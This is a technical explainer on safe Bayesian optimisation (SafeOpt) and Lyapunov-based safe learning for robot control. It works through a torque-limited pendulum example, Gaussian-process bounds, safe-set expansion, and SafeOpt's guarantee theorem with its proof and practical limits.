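# Safe Bayesian optimisation and Lyapunov-based safe learning for control: guarantees and limitations

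## What do these methods promise, and what must be known before learning starts?

Safe learning for control, a field between control engineering and machine learning, studies how controllers can improve through experiments on a real machine without breaking anything. A controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers usually design one from a mathematical model of the machine and then adjust it by hand, because no model captures friction, wear and flexible joints exactly. A learning algorithm can take over the adjusting, but it learns by trial and error, and a bad trial on hardware can burn out a motor or crash a drone.

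Two families of methods offer mathematical guarantees against such trials. Safe Bayesian optimisation adjusts a few numbers in a fixed controller and tries only values that a statistical model certifies as acceptable. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. Lyapunov-based learning, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, builds a model of how the machine moves and explores only states from which the machine provably returns to its target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presented one such algorithm. Each guarantee is a theorem, so it applies only when its premises are true, and the engineer has to supply those premises before the first trial.

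### One pendulum, two ways to learn

Take a rigid rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at its pivot, which has to hold the rod upright. Write $\theta$ for the angle from the vertical, $m$ for the mass, $l$ for the length, $g$ for gravity, $b$ for friction and $u$ for the motor's torque. The motion follows

$$ml^2\ddot\theta = mgl\sin\theta - b\dot\theta + u, \qquad |u|\le \bar u .$$

The state of the system at any moment consists of the angle and the angular velocity. The limit $\bar u$ on the torque makes the problem dangerous. In *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, Demirhan Coskun, Coskun and colleagues work with a physical pendulum of 0.676 kg and 0.45 m, on which gravity exerts a torque of at most about 2.98 newton metres, and simulate motors with a half, a quarter and an eighth of that torque. With half the torque,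 the motor can hold the pendulum still only up to 30 degrees, because the sine of 30 degrees is one half. If the pendulum is released at rest beyond that angle, it falls whatever the controller does. With an eighth of the torque, the limit is about 7 degrees.

A simple controller applies $u=-K_0\theta-K_1\dot\theta$, where the gains $K_0$ and $K_1$ are the controller parameters. For this pendulum, $K_0$ must exceed 2.98 newton metres per radian, or gravity outweighs the correction even at tiny angles. But Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that a high-gain controller may track its target closely on average and still overshoot and exceed the limits of its motors.

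One way to learn is to treat everything except the gains as a black box. The engineer picks a pair of gains, lets the machine run, and scores the whole run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a pole balanced on a moving cart. In each 30-second trial, the cart must follow three jumps in its reference position, and the score to minimise is a weighted average of state errors and motor effort. The example tunes one of the controller's four gains without using the equations of motion. Tens of trials may suffice, whereas deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning with large neural networks) typically needs millions of interactions. However, the result can never be better than the controller's fixed form allows.

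The other way is to learn how the system moves. In discrete time the next state is $x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)$, with $F$ partly unknown, and a policy $\pi$ maps the current state to a control action. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) start from a pendulum model with too low a mass and no friction, fit a statistical model to its errors, and use a small neural network as the policy. Every time step now gives information about $F$, and safety has to be judged separately at each state. For the pendulum, this means checking whether a given torque, applied at a given angle and speed, leaves it in a state from which it can still recover.

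### Two meanings of safety

In gain tuning, safety is defined per trial. Let $a$ be the controller parameters and $f(a)$ a safety measure that we observe with some noise in each trial. Every trial $n$ must satisfy $f(a_n)\ge h$, where $h$ is the safety threshold. Suppose the pendulum starts each trial upright with the same push, a frame catches it at 30 degrees, and the safety measure is one minus the largest angle divided by 30 degrees. A threshold of 0.5 then forbids any swing beyond 15 degrees. Several safety measures can apply at once, and one might be a robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during the trial.

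Lyapunov-based learning defines safety as a property of states. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the system converges to the target without leaving the set. Exploration must never take the system out of this region, and policy updates must not shrink it.

A controller can meet one requirement without meeting the other. Gains that pass the test after a gentle push may fail after a hard one, because the score covers only the task on which it was measured. Berkenkamp and colleagues made this criticism of safe Bayesian optimisation in 2017, noting that its policies are specific to a task and that the machine needs a reset between trials. Conversely, a pendulum can swing out to 20 degrees, which violates the angle threshold, and still be well inside its region of attraction.

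Both promises are stricter than what many related methods aim for. Stenger and colleagues distinguish safe Bayesian optimisation from constrained Bayesian optimisation, where only the final setting has to satisfy the limits, and from methods that expect some trials to crash and learn from the crashes. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) consider the strict version the wrong tool when a crash only wastes a run, because tolerating a few failures allows bolder exploration and may lead to a better controller.

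### Why nothing works without assumptions

Without prior assumptions, the scores measured at some gains place no limit on the scores at others. If a gain of 10 has scored 0.9, a gain of 10.001 could still score zero, because some function passes through every measured score and drops to zero right beside them, and no finite number of trials can exclude it. Sui and colleagues call the unrestricted problem "a hopeless task". The same holds for dynamics, because a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can produce entirely different behaviour. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safe exploration without prior knowledge is generally ill-posed, because no policy can be certified. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) makes a similar point about learned models, whose worst-case error nobody can estimate in a general setting.

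No earlier data can justify the first trial, so the engineer also has to name an initial safe set, meaning inputs already known to be safe. The algorithm then enlarges this set by certifying more inputs. In robotics, a simulation or experience often supplies a starting point that is safe but performs badly, which is good enough.

Moving safely from the starting point to new inputs requires a known limit on how abruptly the unknown function can change. The simplest such limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which satisfies $|f(a)-f(a')|\le L\,|a-a'|$ for all pairs of inputs. If a gain of 10 scores exactly 0.9 and $L$ is 0.5 per unit of gain, no gain within 0.8 units of 10 can score below the safety threshold of 0.5. If the measurement could be off by 0.1, the safe distance shrinks to 0.6 units.

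### Predicting the score of an untried setting

A Lipschitz constant gives worst-case bounds but no best estimate of the function's value. Most methods add a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. Under a GP, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normally distributed. The kernel $k(a,a')$ determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is $k(a,a')=\exp\!\big(-(a-a')^2/2\ell^2\big)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how fast the correlation fades as the inputs move apart. With $\ell=2$, the correlation between scores is 0.88 for gains of 10 and 11 and nearly zero for gains of 10 and 2.

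After $n$ noisy scores $\mathbf y_n$, a GP with prior mean zero predicts the score at $a$ by giving the past scores the weights

$$\mathbf w(a)=(\mathbf K_n+\lambda \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k_n(a),$$

which determine the posterior mean and variance:

$$\mu_n(a)=\mathbf w(a)^{\top}\mathbf y_n,\qquad \sigma_n^2(a)=k(a,a)-\mathbf w(a)^{\top}\mathbf k_n(a).$$

Here $\mathbf K_n$ holds the kernel's values between all pairs of tried settings, $\mathbf k_n(a)$ holds those between $a$ and each tried setting, $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise, and $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores. The variance starts at its prior value and falls near the data; the scores themselves do not enter it. The bounds on the unknown function are then $\mu_n(a)\pm\beta\sigma_n(a)$, with $\beta$ the confidence width. (Some papers write $\sqrt\beta$ for the same multiplier.)

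With a single score of 0.9 at a gain of 10, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\beta=2$, the formulas give the following values.

| Gain | Correlation with gain 10 | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 10.3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.48 | −0.17 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

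The lower bound stays above the threshold of 0.5 only up to a distance of about 0.3. One measurement is not enough to certify a gain of 11, even though it looks good on the prediction alone.

For such bounds to mean anything, the true function has to suit the kernel, and the RKHS norm measures how well it does. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps and their limits. For $f=\sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,a_i)$ the norm is

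$$\|f\|_k=\Big(\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(a_i,a_j)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A single bump of height 0.9 has norm 0.9. Abrupt changes cost far more, as an inequality shows that *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also builds on. For a kernel with $k(a,a)=1$,

$$|f(a)-f(a')|\le \|f\|_k\sqrt{2-2k(a,a')}.$$

In the pendulum example, a function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.05 between gains of 10 and 10.1. A drop from 1 to 0 over that distance requires a norm of at least 20, and a function with a discontinuous drop has no finite norm. For this kernel, the inequality also gives a Lipschitz constant of $\|f\|_k/\ell$, which for norm 1 is the 0.5 used above. The norm depends on the kernel. Doubling the length scale raises the norm required for the same drop to at least 40, so a bound on the norm is meaningful only once the kernel is fixed.

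One more quantity decides how wide the bounds must be. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, measure what a set of trials reveals about the function by

$$I=\tfrac12\log\det\!\big(\mathbf I+\lambda^{-1}\mathbf K_n\big).$$

The information gain $\gamma_n$ is the largest value that any $n$ inputs can reach. In the example, the first trial yields 2.31 units (natural logarithm). A repeat at the same gain adds only 0.34, whereas a trial at a gain of 2 would add another 2.31. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable in general, but always picking the most uncertain input reaches at least 63 per cent of the maximum. For common kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than the number of trials. Fiedler and colleagues explain that, in the bound most analyses of SafeOpt use, $\beta$ is the RKHS norm plus a noise term that grows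 with the information gain and with the certainty the engineer requires.

### Ordinary Bayesian optimisation and its dangerous trials

Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to find the best input of an expensive unknown function in few trials. It begins with a handful of initial runs and fits the GP to their scores. An acquisition function, which the computer can evaluate without touching the machine, then rates every candidate setting by how useful a trial there would be. The machine runs the top-rated setting, the new score joins the data, and the cycle repeats until the budget is gone. A standard acquisition function is the upper confidence bound of Srinivas and colleagues, which selects

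$$a_{n+1}=\arg\max_a\;\mu_n(a)+\beta\sigma_n(a).$$

A setting can win because its predicted score is high or because nobody knows much about it.

The second reason creates the danger. In the table above, a gain of 2 lets the pendulum fall, yet its upper bound is 2.00, compared with 1.09 for the gain of 10 that has just worked. The rule would actually choose a gain of about 7.3 or 12.7 next, far outside the narrow band that the lower bound certifies as safe. The first trials are also risky. In the cart example of Stenger and colleagues, the first three gains are random, and an early choice by the algorithm lies on the edge of the permitted range. Sui and colleagues tested the upper-confidence rule on artificial functions, film ratings and recordings of spinal stimulation in injured rats. It sampled below the safety threshold in all three, and did so rather quickly in the rat data, where methods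 that kept to a certified safe set still covered a large part of the reachable settings.

### From energy to the region of attraction

The main tool for establishing safety state by state is the Lyapunov function, which is older than any learning algorithm. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces it with a hanging pendulum that has no motor. The pendulum's equation of motion has no convenient closed-form solution, but its total energy changes at the rate $-b\dot\theta^2$, which is never positive. We can therefore conclude that friction drains the energy until the pendulum comes to rest, without computing its path.

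A Lyapunov function $V$ generalises the energy. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the decrease condition requires it to be smaller after each step than before:

$$V\big(F(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x).$$

A level set contains all states with $V(x)\le c$ for a chosen value $c$. If the dynamics have no jumps and the decrease condition holds at every state of a level set except the target, the level set is a region of attraction. The next state has a lower value of $V$, so it is also in the set, and the condition applies again. The condition must hold throughout the set because a decrease at one state proves little if $V$ might rise from the next. Verification means establishing by computer that a condition holds at all states of a region, not just the sampled ones.

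Tedrake works through a system with one state, $\dot x=-x+x^3$. With $V=\tfrac12x^2$, the rate of change is $\dot V=-x^2+x^4$, which is negative for every nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1. A trajectory that starts at 0.8 therefore converges to zero, while one that starts at 1.2 diverges. In this example the level sets of $V$ fill the entire true region of attraction, but they usually cover only part of it, and finding a good $V$ is hard. For the torque-limited pendulum the true region has no convenient formula, so Demirhan Coskun and colleagues approximate it by simulating from 100,000 starting states.

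Learning can widen the range of states from which a return is guaranteed. In a variation on the example, the system is $\dot x=-x+\alpha x^3$, and the engineer knows only that $\alpha$ lies between 0.75 and 1.5. The decrease condition has to hold for the worst value, which guarantees a return only from $|x|<0.82$. If measurements narrow $\alpha$ to between 0.9 and 1.1, the guaranteed range widens to $|x|<0.95$, even though the system itself has not changed. Lyapunov-based learning does the same with a GP in place of the interval for $\alpha$.

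### How strong is the guarantee?

Tedrake's example carries a deterministic guarantee. Given the equation, no start between −1 and 1 ever escapes, and chance plays no part.

Learning from noisy data usually allows only a guarantee with high probability. In the form that Fiedler and colleagues state for SafeOpt, the lower bound $\ell_n$ and the upper bound $u_n$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb P\big[\ell_n(a)\le f(a)\le u_n(a)\ \text{for all } a \text{ and all } n\ge1\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

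The words "for all" mean that the guarantee covers the whole learning campaign, not each trial separately. With $\delta=0.05$, at least 95 of 100 complete campaigns should on average pass without a violation. A failure rate of 1 per cent per trial is a much weaker guarantee, because over 100 independent trials it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The probability refers to the noise in the data, while $f$ stays fixed, which suits an engineer who has one particular pendulum. If the true function has a larger RKHS norm than the engineer assumed, the 95 per cent figure is no longer proven.

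A guarantee in expectation limits only an average. In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues contrast their own high-probability result with constrained policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method whose constraints hold in expectation. Suppose the average peak angle must stay below 15 degrees. If sixty runs peak at 4 degrees and forty hit the frame at 30, the average is 14.4 degrees and the requirement is met, so such a guarantee is almost useless for a machine that breaks when it falls.

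The 2015 theorem also guarantees that SafeOpt comes within a chosen accuracy of the best setting it can reach safely from its initial safe set. The 2017 theorem guarantees that the Lyapunov algorithm eventually explores everything safely reachable for the given Lyapunov function. Neither guarantees finding the best controller overall, since a better one may lie beyond a band of dangerous settings.

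### What the engineer has to supply

The assumptions behind these methods have changed little in a decade. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* still requires a known bound on the RKHS norm of the model error and prior knowledge good enough to certify one safe policy. Earlier proofs assume sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces this with the weaker assumption that a computer can sample the noise, but it still requires the RKHS norm to be known.

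The Lyapunov column below follows the 2017 algorithm. Its theory assumes that a Lyapunov function is given, and the energy of a rough physical model is a suggested candidate. The same model can supply the initial policy, because most models are accurate near the target and get worse further out.

| The engineer supplies | Safe Bayesian optimisation | Lyapunov-based learning |
|---|---|---|
| A safe start | At least one setting of the controller parameters that meets every safety threshold | A policy that stabilises the system in some small region around the target |
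| A smoothness bound | A kernel and a bound on the RKHS norm of each safety measure; in the original SafeOpt also a Lipschitz constant | Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy; for the exploration guarantee also a kernel and a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error |
| A noise bound | For the measured score of a run | For the measured next state |
| A Lyapunov function | None | One, before learning starts |
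| Measurements | One value per run for performance and for each safety measure | The full state at every step |

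## How does safe Bayesian optimisation enlarge the set of settings it may try?

SafeOpt starts from the initial safe set and adds a setting only when the data rule out a score below the safety threshold at that setting. Each trial adds data, which may show that more settings are safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* describes SafeOpt as arguably the most popular safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm. Newer methods, such as the one in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), still use the same three sets of settings.

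In the 2015 version, a single function $f$ measures both safety and the performance to maximise, so a setting is safe if it does not perform too badly. The algorithm also needs a finite list $\mathcal A$ of candidate settings, in practice a grid over the range of each controller parameter.

A small example will illustrate the definitions. Let $a$ be the change in a single gain from its current value, on a grid from −1 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The safety threshold $h$ is 0, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is 2, and the engineer knows only that $a=0$ is safe. The true scores, which are hidden from the algorithm, fall in a straight line from 1.4 at $a=-1$, through 0.9 at $a=0$, to −0.1 at $a=2$, then rise to 1.7 at $a=3$. The settings 1.9 and 2.0 are therefore unsafe, and the best setting, $a=3$, lies beyond them.

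### Bounds that only tighten

Before trial $n$, SafeOpt takes the interval between the GP's bounds for every setting,

$$Q_n(a)=\big[\mu_{n-1}(a)-\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}(a),\ \mu_{n-1}(a)+\beta_n\sigma_{n-1}(a)\big],$$

and keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals:

$$C_n(a)=C_{n-1}(a)\cap Q_n(a).$$

The interval $C_n(a)$ runs from the lower bound $\ell_n(a)$ to the upper bound $u_n(a)$, and its width $w_n(a)=u_n(a)-\ell_n(a)$ measures how uncertain the score still is.

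Suppose a setting's estimated score lies between 0.5 and 1.1 after three trials and between 0.4 and 1.0 after four. The interval can shift down because a noisy measurement moves the GP's prediction and because $\beta_n$ grows with the number of trials. The intersection of the two intervals, 0.5 to 1.0, contains the true score if both intervals do. When intervals are intersected this way, lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise, so a setting stays certified once the algorithm has certified it. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that their proof requires this because it must rule out a safe set that shrinks between trials.

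The starting intervals encode the engineer's prior knowledge. For settings in the initial safe set $S_0$, $C_0(a)$ is $[h,\infty)$, which means only that they are safe. For all other settings, $C_0(a)$ is the whole real line.

### Certifying a setting nobody has tried

The safe set follows from the lower bounds and the Lipschitz constant:

$$S_n=\bigcup_{a\in S_{n-1}}\big\{a'\in\mathcal A:\ \ell_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ge h\big\}.$$

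All settings within a distance of $(\ell_n(a)-h)/L$ of a safe setting $a$ are therefore safe too. In the example, suppose the first trial, at 0, gives a lower bound of 0.8. The function changes by at most 2 per unit, so it cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.4, and the certified set grows from one setting to the nine from −0.4 to 0.4.

SafeOpt certifies 0.4 using only its neighbour at 0, and the GP's own lower bound at 0.4 may still be far below the threshold. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this expansion indirect, because SafeOpt reduces the uncertainty at a safe setting and then extrapolates from there, using a constant $L$ that is the same everywhere and never adapts to the data. In the example, the scores around 0 change by only 0.5 per unit, a quarter of what $L$ allows. Even after a hundred trials, the algorithm still extrapolates as if they could fall at the full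 rate.

Sui and colleagues mention a less conservative version that also accepts any setting whose own GP lower bound reaches the threshold. This version is still provably safe, though with a weaker limit on the number of trials, and it became the basis for most work on robots.

### Choosing the next trial

Within the safe set, a trial can be useful for two reasons, and SafeOpt keeps a separate list for each. The potential maximisers are the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best:

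$$M_n=\big\{a\in S_n:\ u_n(a)\ge \max_{a'\in S_n}\ell_n(a')\big\}.$$

A setting drops off this list when even its upper bound is below the lower bound of some other safe setting. The potential expanders are the safe settings where a good result could certify something new:

$$G_n=\big\{a\in S_n:\ u_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ge h\ \text{ for some } a'\in\mathcal A\setminus S_n\big\}.$$

This condition has the same form as the one for the safe set, but uses the upper bound instead of the lower. A certified setting meets it if the safe set would grow were that setting's true score as high as the data still allow. Using the upper bound is safe here because it only affects which of the certified settings are considered worth trying.

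SafeOpt then runs the setting with the widest interval on either list,

$$a_n=\arg\max_{a\in M_n\cup G_n} w_n(a),$$

adds the measured score to the data, updates the GP and starts again. If the engineer wants to stop, the best available choice is the safe setting with the highest lower bound, $\hat a_n=\arg\max_{a\in S_n}\ell_n(a)$.

Assume that each trial in the example narrows the bounds at the tried setting to 0.1 on either side of the true score. After trials at 0, 0.4 and −0.4, the interval at 0.4 is 0.6 to 0.8 and the interval at −0.4 is 1.0 to 1.2. The setting 0.4 is no longer a potential maximiser, because its upper bound is below the lower bound at −0.4. It is still a potential expander, because its lower bound certifies settings only up to 0.7, while its upper bound would also certify the setting 0.8. Once a trial at 0.7 has certified the setting 0.8, the setting 0.4 is on neither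 list and SafeOpt never returns to it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the rule explores almost exclusively at first, because the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set. When measurements there approach the threshold, the algorithm alternates between expanding the safe set and refining its estimate of the best setting. The algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) instead finishes expanding the safe set before it starts to optimise.

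Simpler rules would be just as safe. One could always run the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set, but this wastes trials on settings that can neither be the best nor enlarge the set. One could also restrict the ordinary upper-confidence rule to certified settings, but it may then miss a better peak that can be reached safely. If the scores in the example stopped falling at 0.4 and later rose to 1.7, there would be a safe route to the higher peak. SafeOpt would cross the low stretch in steps of 0.3, since a trial at the edge would have a lower bound of 0.6 each time. The restricted upper-confidence rule would stay near −1, where scores of 1.4 look much better than anything at the edge.

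Sui and colleagues compared this restricted, greedy rule with SafeOpt on 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 safe starting points for each function and 100 trials per run. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best score that could be reached safely. The greedy rule sometimes failed to test low-scoring settings just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. On the film ratings, SafeOpt reached only a slightly larger set of films, and on the spinal-stimulation data the two rules collected nearly the same average scores. Trials below the threshold were very rare with either rule, but some occurred.

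*Transductive Active Learning* criticises SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in every direction, including those where no good setting can lie, and proposes a method that expands it only towards settings that might be optimal.

### A complete run along one edge

The next table shows how the right-hand edge of the safe set moves in the example. In each row, SafeOpt tries the outermost certified setting, and the lower bound ends up 0.1 below the true score.

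| Trial at | True score | Lower bound | Certified distance | Safe set now ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 1.3 |

The steps get shorter as the scores approach the threshold, because the margin above the threshold limits how far each step can go. At 1.3 the certified distance is smaller than the grid spacing, so the safe set stops growing. The settings from 1.4 to 1.8 are also safe, but the algorithm cannot prove it.

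On the other side, the scores rise and the safe set grows quickly. A trial at −0.4 gives a lower bound of 1.0, which certifies every setting down to −0.9 as safe, and the next trial reaches the end of the grid. The final recommendation is −1, with a lower bound of 1.3.

### The safely reachable region

How far could any cautious algorithm get from the same start? Sui and colleagues answer with an operator that adds to a set $S$ everything that one more step could certify, if the algorithm knew the scores inside $S$ up to an error of $\varepsilon$:

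$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\big\{a'\in\mathcal A:\ f(a)-\varepsilon-L\,|a-a'|\ge h\ \text{ for some } a\in S\big\}.$$

Applying the operator to $S_0$ repeatedly until the set stops changing gives the safely reachable region $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. An algorithm that relies on the Lipschitz constant and knows scores only to within $\varepsilon$ cannot certify any setting outside this region as safe. The region depends on the true function $f$, so the engineer cannot compute it beforehand.

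In the example, the region ends at 1.5 if the algorithm has exact scores, at 1.3 with an error of 0.1, as in the table, and at 1.1 with an error of 0.2. With exact scores and a finer grid spacing of 0.01, the region would extend to 1.77, close to the true limit of 1.8, because much smaller steps would still count as progress.

SafeOpt cannot reach the peak at 3 with any choice of grid or accuracy. The neighbourhood certified from a safe setting has no holes, so if it included any setting beyond 2.0, it would also include the unsafe settings in between. Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) illustrate the same situation with two separate safe regions, where SafeOpt misses the global optimum if it starts in the wrong one. An engineer who knows a safe setting on the far side can include it in $S_0$, and SafeOpt will then explore from both sides.

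A bad start can also limit the search within a single region. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning mobile networks, warns that a poorly chosen initial safe set combined with cautious bounds may keep the search from ever leaving its starting region. This would happen in the example if the only known safe setting were 1.5. Its true score is 0.15, and even knowing that score exactly would certify only settings within 0.075 of it, which is less than one grid step.

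Later work defines the region differently but does not remove the limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the GP itself instead of the Lipschitz constant, and counts a setting as reachable if every well-behaved function that fits the assumptions would allow a safe path to it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the algorithm selects whole policies, proves near-optimality only among the safe policies that safe updates can reach from the initial ones.

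### The theorem

The guarantee for SafeOpt has five premises:

- The function $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$.
- Its RKHS norm does not exceed the bound that the engineer has assumed.
- The noise is bounded and averages zero, whatever happened in earlier trials.
- The initial safe set is not empty and contains only safe settings.
- The confidence width $\beta_n$ is large enough for the intervals to contain $f$ at all settings and in all trials with probability at least $1-\delta$.

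Choose an accuracy $\varepsilon>0$ and let $n^*$ be the smallest positive integer that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the information gain, $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the GP, and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings in the safely reachable region for exactly known scores. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both of the following hold:

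$$f(a_n)\ge h\quad\text{for every trial } n\ge 1,$$

$$f(\hat a_n)\ \ge \max_{a\in\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(a)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } n\ge n^*.$$

The first line means that no trial is ever unsafe. The second means that after at most $n^*$ trials, the recommended setting scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting in the safely reachable region. In the example, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the best reachable score is 1.4, so the recommended setting must score at least 1.2. The stated probability applies to both lines holding together, so the engineer does not have to add up two risks.

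SafeOpt itself never uses $\varepsilon$, but the engineer can end the search once no interval in $M_n\cup G_n$ is wider than $\varepsilon$. The recommendation then has the stated accuracy, even if the search ends long before $n^*$.

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the theorem to sub-Gaussian noise and to several safety measures separate from performance. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* proves a version that uses the RKHS norm and the kernel instead of the Lipschitz constant, so the engineer has one fewer number to supply.

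### Why the search cannot stall

The proof uses probability only to show that all the intervals probably contain the true function. If they do, the rest follows deterministically.

Safety takes one line. If a setting $a$ vouches for $a'$, then

$$h\ \le\ \ell_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ \le\ f(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ \le\ f(a').$$

The first inequality is the condition for membership in the safe set, the second holds because $\ell_n$ is a true lower bound, and the third is the Lipschitz property. Since SafeOpt tries only members of the safe set, it never tries an unsafe setting.

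The harder part is to show that the algorithm keeps making progress. A trial at a very uncertain setting reveals a lot about the function, and the information gain limits how much $n$ trials can reveal in total. In terms of the widths at the tried settings, this gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j(a_j)^2\ \le\ C_1\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n .$$

During a stretch of trials in which the safe set does not grow, upper bounds fall and lower bounds rise, so the two lists can only lose members and the remaining members' intervals can only narrow. Each trial in the stretch therefore has a width no greater than the one before. After $m$ such trials, the latest width is at most $\sqrt{C_1\beta_n^2\gamma_n/m}$, since otherwise the squared widths would add up to more than the limit. Once $m$ reaches $C_1\beta_n^2\gamma_n/\varepsilon^2$, every interval on the two lists has a width of at most $\varepsilon$.

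At this point the safe set must either grow or already contain all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. Suppose that some setting in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is missing. Then some missing setting $a'$ is one step away, meaning that some safe $a$ satisfies $f(a)-\varepsilon-L|a-a'|\ge h$. The upper bound at $a$ is at least $f(a)$, so $a$ is a potential expander and its interval has a width of at most $\varepsilon$. Its lower bound is therefore at least $f(a)-\varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $a'$, so the safe set grows.

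Every growth step adds at least one setting, and a safe set based on valid bounds never extends beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so the number of growth steps is at most the number of settings in that region. Multiplying the longest possible stretch by the number of stretches gives the condition for $n^*$.

The recommended setting's true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best true score in the final safe set. The best setting in that set is always a potential maximiser, because its upper bound is at least its true score and no other safe setting has a lower bound above that score. Its interval is also at most $\varepsilon$ wide, so its lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score. The recommended setting has a lower bound at least as high, and its true score is at least its lower bound.

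### How large is the number of trials?

The theorem's $n^*$ is finite only if $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. A finite grid ensures this for the confidence width in the 2015 paper, because the information gain then grows at most logarithmically with the number of trials. The question is open for more general noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* does not prove that its confidence width grows slowly enough, and notes that some noise distributions would make it grow too fast. The width grew slowly enough in the paper's test, which ran 200 trials on a simulated robot arm with two controller parameters.

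The bound $n^*$ is finite but can still be too large to be useful in practice, as the example shows. For a kernel with $k(a,a)=1$, a single trial yields an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\lambda)$, so $C_1\gamma_n$ is at least 4 whatever the noise. With $\beta=2$, which is lower than the proof would normally allow, and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the theorem allows for at least $4\cdot 2^2/0.2^2=400$ trials for each stretch. The safely reachable region contains 26 settings, from −1 to 1.5, so $n^*$ is at least $27\cdot 400=10{,}800$, whereas the run in the table took eight trials to bring one edge to its limit.

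The budget is so large because the proof covers the worst case, in which each stretch of trials adds only one setting and the uncertainty then has to shrink again. A real trial often certifies several settings at once and, through the kernel, narrows the confidence intervals of their neighbours. In an illustration by Sui and colleagues, the safe set nearly fills the reachable region after 100 trials.

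The budget given by the formula also depends on choices that hardly affect the difficulty of the task. Refining the grid from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of reachable settings to 278 and the minimum budget to 111,600 trials, although neighbouring settings on the finer grid have almost the same score. Halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling $\beta$ quadruples the budget. Wide intervals also increase the number of trials needed in practice. Sui and colleagues and *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* both warn that overly conservative bounds slow their algorithms considerably. The grid also becomes too large with several controller parameters, since 41 values per gain already make 1,681 settings for two gains.

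### When a bound is wrong

If the intervals do not contain the true function, neither line of the theorem applies. Suppose the true score at 0 is 0.5 instead of 0.9, but the algorithm still uses a lower bound of 0.8. SafeOpt certifies 0.4 as before, but if the function falls by 2 per unit, the true score there is −0.3, and the next trial may break the machine.

Intersecting the intervals makes such an error permanent, because the algorithm keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed, even if later measurements correct the GP's interval downwards. The intersection becomes empty only if a new interval lies entirely below the old one, and an empty intersection shows that some assumption has failed.

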